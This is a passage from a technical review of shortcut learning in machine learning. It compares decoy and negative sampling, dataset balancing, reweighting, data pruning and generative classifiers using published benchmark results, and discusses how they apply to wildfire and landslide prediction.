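For the same reason, the matching may have removed real information. When Zhou and colleagues trained and tested models on the matched sets alone, the best model's enrichment in the top 10% was 1.12, barely better than guessing. About half the proteins had fewer than 50 actives, which makes learning hard. But the score was also low because the researchers had rejected every set that a random forest could separate well.

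Using molecules that tested inactive in the laboratory as negatives avoids the need to guess which molecules do not bind. According to *Benchmarking Single-Pose Docking, Consensus Rescoring, and Supervised ML on the LIT-PCBA Library* (2026), the LIT-PCBA collection contains hundreds of thousands of such molecules. Laboratory testing greatly reduces the risk of unlabelled positives, but it does not make the inactive molecules resemble the active ones. It is also expensive, and LIT-PCBA covers only 15 proteins.

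A simpler precaution is to train models on only part of the input. The review *Scoring Functions for Protein-Ligand Binding Affinity Prediction Using Structure-based Deep Learning* relays advice to test one model that receives only the molecule and another that receives only the protein. A high score from either model would show that the data can be separated without information about how the molecule and protein interact.

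### When removing one shortcut exposes another

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) measures how balancing one shortcut in image data affects a second. It introduces UrbanCars, a dataset in which a network must tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. Each image shows a car pasted onto a background, with an object added beside it. In the training images, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does the object. For example, a city car usually stands in an alley beside a fire hydrant.

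They then balanced the training set by discarding images. The table gives accuracy in percent, calculated from their results. "Misleading" means the cue suggests the wrong type of car.

| Training set | Usual mix | Only background misleading | Only object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Balanced on background | 92.6 | 93.9 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
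| Balanced on object | 93.1 | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |
| Balanced on both | 71.1 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 64.8 |

Balancing the background stopped misleading backgrounds from lowering accuracy, but accuracy with a misleading object fell from 86.4% to 56.2%. Balancing the object caused a larger drop in accuracy with a misleading background, from 82.3% to 32.9%. Li and colleagues conclude that reducing reliance on one shortcut increases reliance on the other.

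The first case has a simpler explanation. When only the object is misleading, the background still helps an ordinary network find the right answer. A network trained on balanced backgrounds no longer has that help, so it makes more mistakes even if it gives the object the same weight as before. Averaged over both kinds of background, accuracy with a misleading object was 57% before balancing and 56% after, so there is little evidence that the network relies more on the object.

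The second case looks like a real increase. Averaged over both kinds of object, accuracy with a misleading background fell from 55% to 32%. The network apparently relied more on the background once the object no longer helped, although the smaller training set may also have contributed.

Balancing on both cues evened out accuracy, which varied by only about six points between the columns, but the network became much worse overall, probably because so little data was left. Only ten of the 4,000 images of each type (0.25%) had both cues misleading. Cutting all eight combinations of car, background and object down to ten images each leaves 80 of the original 8,000.

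The problem was therefore more the discarded data than the balancing. A method called DI, which used the same labels for both cues but kept all the images, was 89.0% accurate on the usual mix and at least 86.8% accurate in every other column. Researchers who can name and measure several shortcuts may do better with such a method than by subsampling on all of them.

Li and colleagues also studied ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of its training images of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, and networks had learned to associate watermarks with cartons. When they added a watermark to every test image, creating a test set they called ImageNet-W, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a common network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

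Training on photographs repainted in other styles made a network less dependent on texture, as intended. But the watermark then raised its accuracy on cartons by 36 percentage points, up from 30. This increase is weak evidence because ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, so six points is three images. The UrbanCars results are much more convincing.

Li and colleagues' own remedy is to train a separate final layer for each kind of altered image and combine the layers' predictions. With this method, accuracy on UrbanCars fell by 2.1 points when the background was misleading, 2.7 when the object was misleading and 5.9 when both were. The method needs no labels for individual images, but the researcher must know every type of shortcut and have a way to alter it.

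### When the negatives are artificial

If the pool has no suitable negatives, researchers can generate some. *Generating property-matched decoy molecules using deep learning* describes DeepCoy, a network that generates decoys to match the physical properties of given actives. Its decoys for DUD-E matched those properties better than the original DUD-E decoys did. Their average structural similarity to the actives was almost the same (0.26, against 0.25 for the originals), so they should be no more likely to be unlabelled positives.

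Generated negatives can introduce a new shortcut, however, if a model learns to recognise how they were made. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this in document retrieval, where a model learns to rank documents by how well they answer a query. The positives are relevant documents, and the usual "hard" negatives are real documents that resemble the query but do not answer it. The study compared these hard negatives with negatives written by a language model.

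The table gives the quality of the resulting rankings on four collections of queries, where 100 is perfect.

| Training negatives | mMARCO-zh | HotpotQA | NQ | TQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real documents | 68.82 | 55.88 | 77.15 | 56.75 |
| Generated documents | 0.00 | 6.82 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Both | 69.31 | 55.39 | 74.33 | 53.16 |
| Both, with the researchers' remedies | 71.78 | 57.23 | 78.17 | 59.02 |

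Training only on generated negatives failed almost completely. Every positive was a real document and every negative was generated, so the source alone separated the classes. A model that has learned to detect generated text cannot rank a collection of real documents. The same would happen to a fire model trained on observed fires and simulated non-fires if the simulator left any recognisable trace in the data.

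The shortcut developed during training on the mixed set. At first, the generated negatives influenced training slightly more than the real ones. As training went on, the model learned to reject the generated negatives easily, and the probability it gave them fell from 0.058 to 0.00004, while the real negatives remained difficult. The generated negatives still produced large updates to the model, but these updates had less and less to do with relevance.

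Apart from the source problem, many of the generated documents were vague or off topic, and about 24% formed clusters containing no real documents. Bad negatives may therefore partly explain the simple mixture's poor results.

Zhang and colleagues addressed both problems. They had the language model list what makes a document a good answer and then write a version that breaks one of those requirements. During training, they also spread out the generated documents' similarity scores so that the scores revealed less about the source. This second step resembles matching, with source as the unwanted difference, but it changes the model's scores instead of which samples are selected.

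### Reweighting without a named proxy

The remaining methods do not require the researcher to name a proxy, and most of them keep nearly all the data, but they rely on some other assumption instead. Li and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that shortcuts cannot be removed without an assumption, because it is impossible to tell from the training data alone whether a feature is irrelevant.

Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Fine-Grained Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Debiased Learning*, assume that a badly trained model will reveal the shortcut. Their method has four steps:

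1. Train a model on a random 10% of the data. With so little data, it should rely mainly on the easiest cues.
2. In each class, select the half of the samples with the most confident predictions, and train a second model on those alone. Most of these samples should fit the shortcut, so the second model should rely on it even more.
3. Use the second model to predict the class of every sample, and treat its prediction, s, as the value of the shortcut.
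4. Weight each sample so that s has the same distribution in every class, then train the final model.

For a sample with shortcut value s and true class y, the weight is:

w(s, y) = P(s) / P(s | y)

In the worked example, suppose s correctly identifies nearness to a road. Half of all 2,000 samples are near a road, compared with 80% of the positives. Positives near a road get a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and the other positives get 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. Negatives near a road get 2.5, and the other negatives get 0.625. After weighting, half of each class is near a road.

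Because the weights are unequal, the 1,000 samples in each class give about as much precision as 640 equally weighted ones. That is still much better than matching within the same data, which would leave at most 250 negatives. Zhao and Zhang report that, compared with methods that receive the true shortcut labels, the method performs about as well on two-class tasks and considerably better on strongly biased tasks with many classes or several shortcuts.

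The assumption is risky for event data. If the second model learns to recognise dry weather, then s represents dryness, and the weights make dryness equally common among fires and non-fires. This is overmatching, which researchers can introduce without intending to or noticing. They can reduce the risk by checking which measured features s correlates with before using the weights.

A badly trained model may also reveal only one of several shortcuts. On UrbanCars, Li and colleagues found that a network mostly followed the background after one pass through the data and relied more on the object after the second. Two older methods that infer the shortcut from such a network reduced reliance on one cue but increased it on the other, and which cue they reduced depended on when they stopped training the network. Zhao and Zhang designed their method for several shortcuts, but it finds only those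 that the second model has learned.

Reweighting the training samples may have no effect on a network that can fit all of them, as the max-margin analysis showed. It is therefore more promising for simple models on large tables than for large networks on small image sets.

### Pruning the most influential samples

A shortcut may depend on only a few samples. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, drew a line across each of 100 training images from one class of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They then drew the same line on test images from another class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class.

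The result depended on which 100 images had the line. The researchers ranked the images by difficulty, using the network's error on each one early in training. The network relied heavily on the line when they added it to the hardest images, but hardly used it when they added it to the easiest. A network can learn an easy image from the object itself, but the line helps reduce its error on a hard one.

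Mulchandani and Kim therefore remove a small part of the training data that contains these influential samples. Their method does not require knowing what the shortcut is or which samples contain it. This helps when a shortcut is rare. In one of their tests, only 10% of the photographs of men and none of those of women showed glasses, yet networks often misclassified women with glasses. Too few training images showed glasses for the network to treat them differently, so earlier methods could not identify those images. Mulchandani and Kim also report better results than earlier methods on standard tests where the shortcut is common.

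Here, the assumption that the core features fully determine the class replaces the proxy, so a sample is hard only because its core features are hard to learn. That assumption does not hold for fires and landslides. A fire in wet vegetation near a road is a hard sample for a model that relies on dryness, but it may still be a genuine fire. In the worked example, 240 of the 1,000 positives are of this kind. Removing them all would weaken the link between fires and roads, but it would also teach the model that wet roadside vegetation never burns.

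Pruning also conflicts with matching, because Mulchandani and Kim remove hard samples, whereas matching selects negatives that are hard to tell from positives. Pruning these samples could remove some unlabelled positives, but it could also discard the negatives that improved the wildfire model for the western United States.

### Generative classifiers

A generative classifier learns what the inputs of each class look like, p(x | y), and uses Bayes' rule to classify new cases. Unlike an ordinary classifier, it has to model the core features even when a shortcut is enough to classify most samples.

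*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* tested this on five benchmarks, without using information about the shortcuts for training or tuning. The table gives percent accuracy on the worst group or, for Camelyon, on images from a new hospital.

| Benchmark | Task | Ordinary | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | 32.2 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | Hair colour | 50.5 | 69.4 |
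| Camelyon | Cancer in tissue slides | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | Land use in satellite images | 27.5 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | 53.3 | 61.4 |

These gains are large, but the two kinds of classifier also had different architectures. For images, the generative classifiers were diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures, and the ordinary classifiers were ResNets. On CivilComments, the generative classifier also had much lower average accuracy, 79.8% compared with 90.6% for the ordinary one.

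Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, re-examined the claim with closer controls and reached the opposite conclusion. Their main test used artificial tables with one core feature, one shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and several noise columns. They trained an ordinary network with 17,410 parameters and a generative one with 18,440, using the same data and training procedure for both.

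The ordinary network relied on the core feature, while the generative one relied on the majority pattern and failed when the researchers removed the shortcut. Adding more noise columns reduced the generative network's accuracy almost to chance but barely affected the ordinary one. Having to model every feature was supposed to be the generative model's advantage, but it also means modeling irrelevant features. A second pair of networks, based on transformers, gave the same result.

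Kasa and colleagues then had a language model rewrite film reviews, mostly putting the positive ones into young people's slang and the negative ones into Shakespearean English. At the strongest setting, 90% of the reviews followed this pattern. Both kinds of classifier were right about 90% of the time overall. In the worst group, where style and opinion conflicted, the ordinary classifier was right about 27% of the time and the generative one almost never.

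On CivilComments, which both projects used, the generative models again did worse in the worst group, contrary to the 2025 result. The projects used different training procedures and model designs, so the disagreement has no single clear cause. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* itself found that, in a simplified setting, which type of classifier does better depends on how strong the shortcut is and how much noise there is.

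Kasa and colleagues got better results with a compromise. They trained a model to generate a comment followed by its label, then had it predict the label directly from the comment. At the largest model size, its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments reached 54%. How a model uses what it learned about the inputs to make a prediction may therefore matter more than whether its training is generative.

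For event data, the controlled tables are the closer comparison, though they are artificial. A more basic objection is that, with enough data, a generative classifier learns the same density ratio as an ordinary one, so in the worked example it would add the same 1.39 for nearness to a road. Generative training can help only if the core feature is more reliable than the shortcut and ordinary training fails to find it. Badly chosen negatives are a different problem, because the shortcut is then often the better predictor in the sample.

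### When an imbalance helps

Balancing can even make the right rule harder to learn, according to *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026). Chou and Hoang trained small transformers to decide whether the sum of five whole numbers is odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number is odd or even. They varied how often the shortcut gave the right answer in training but kept the number of examples at 16,384. The imbalance is between examples that fit the shortcut and examples that contradict it, not between the two classes.

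The table shows how many training runs, out of 30, at some point reached 100% accuracy on test examples where the shortcut always gives the wrong answer.

| Shortcut correct in training | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0 |
| 70% | 2 | 13 |
| 90% | 0 | 23 |

Chou and Hoang's suggested explanation is that, at 90%, a model soon fits most examples with the shortcut, so those examples stop changing it. The few that contradict the shortcut then produce 9 to 17 times as much training signal as the rest and push a large enough model towards the real rule. A smaller model stays with the shortcut. Even in the larger ones, the improvement could be temporary. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of the 30 runs found the rule, but 15 of those later lost it.

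When the shortcut is right only half the time, it carries no information, so the two-layer models that failed at 50% were probably not relying on it and had just not found the rule. The experiment therefore shows that a shortcut can sometimes help a model learn a difficult rule, not that balanced data encourages shortcuts.

To use the method without knowing the proxy, researchers would also have to assume that an exact rule fits every example and that the model is large enough to find it. No exact rule predicts every fire, so a fire model keeps making errors even on cases that fit the shortcut. Chou and Hoang did not test reweighting or any real data, so their result does not justify leaving a known sampling difference in an event dataset.
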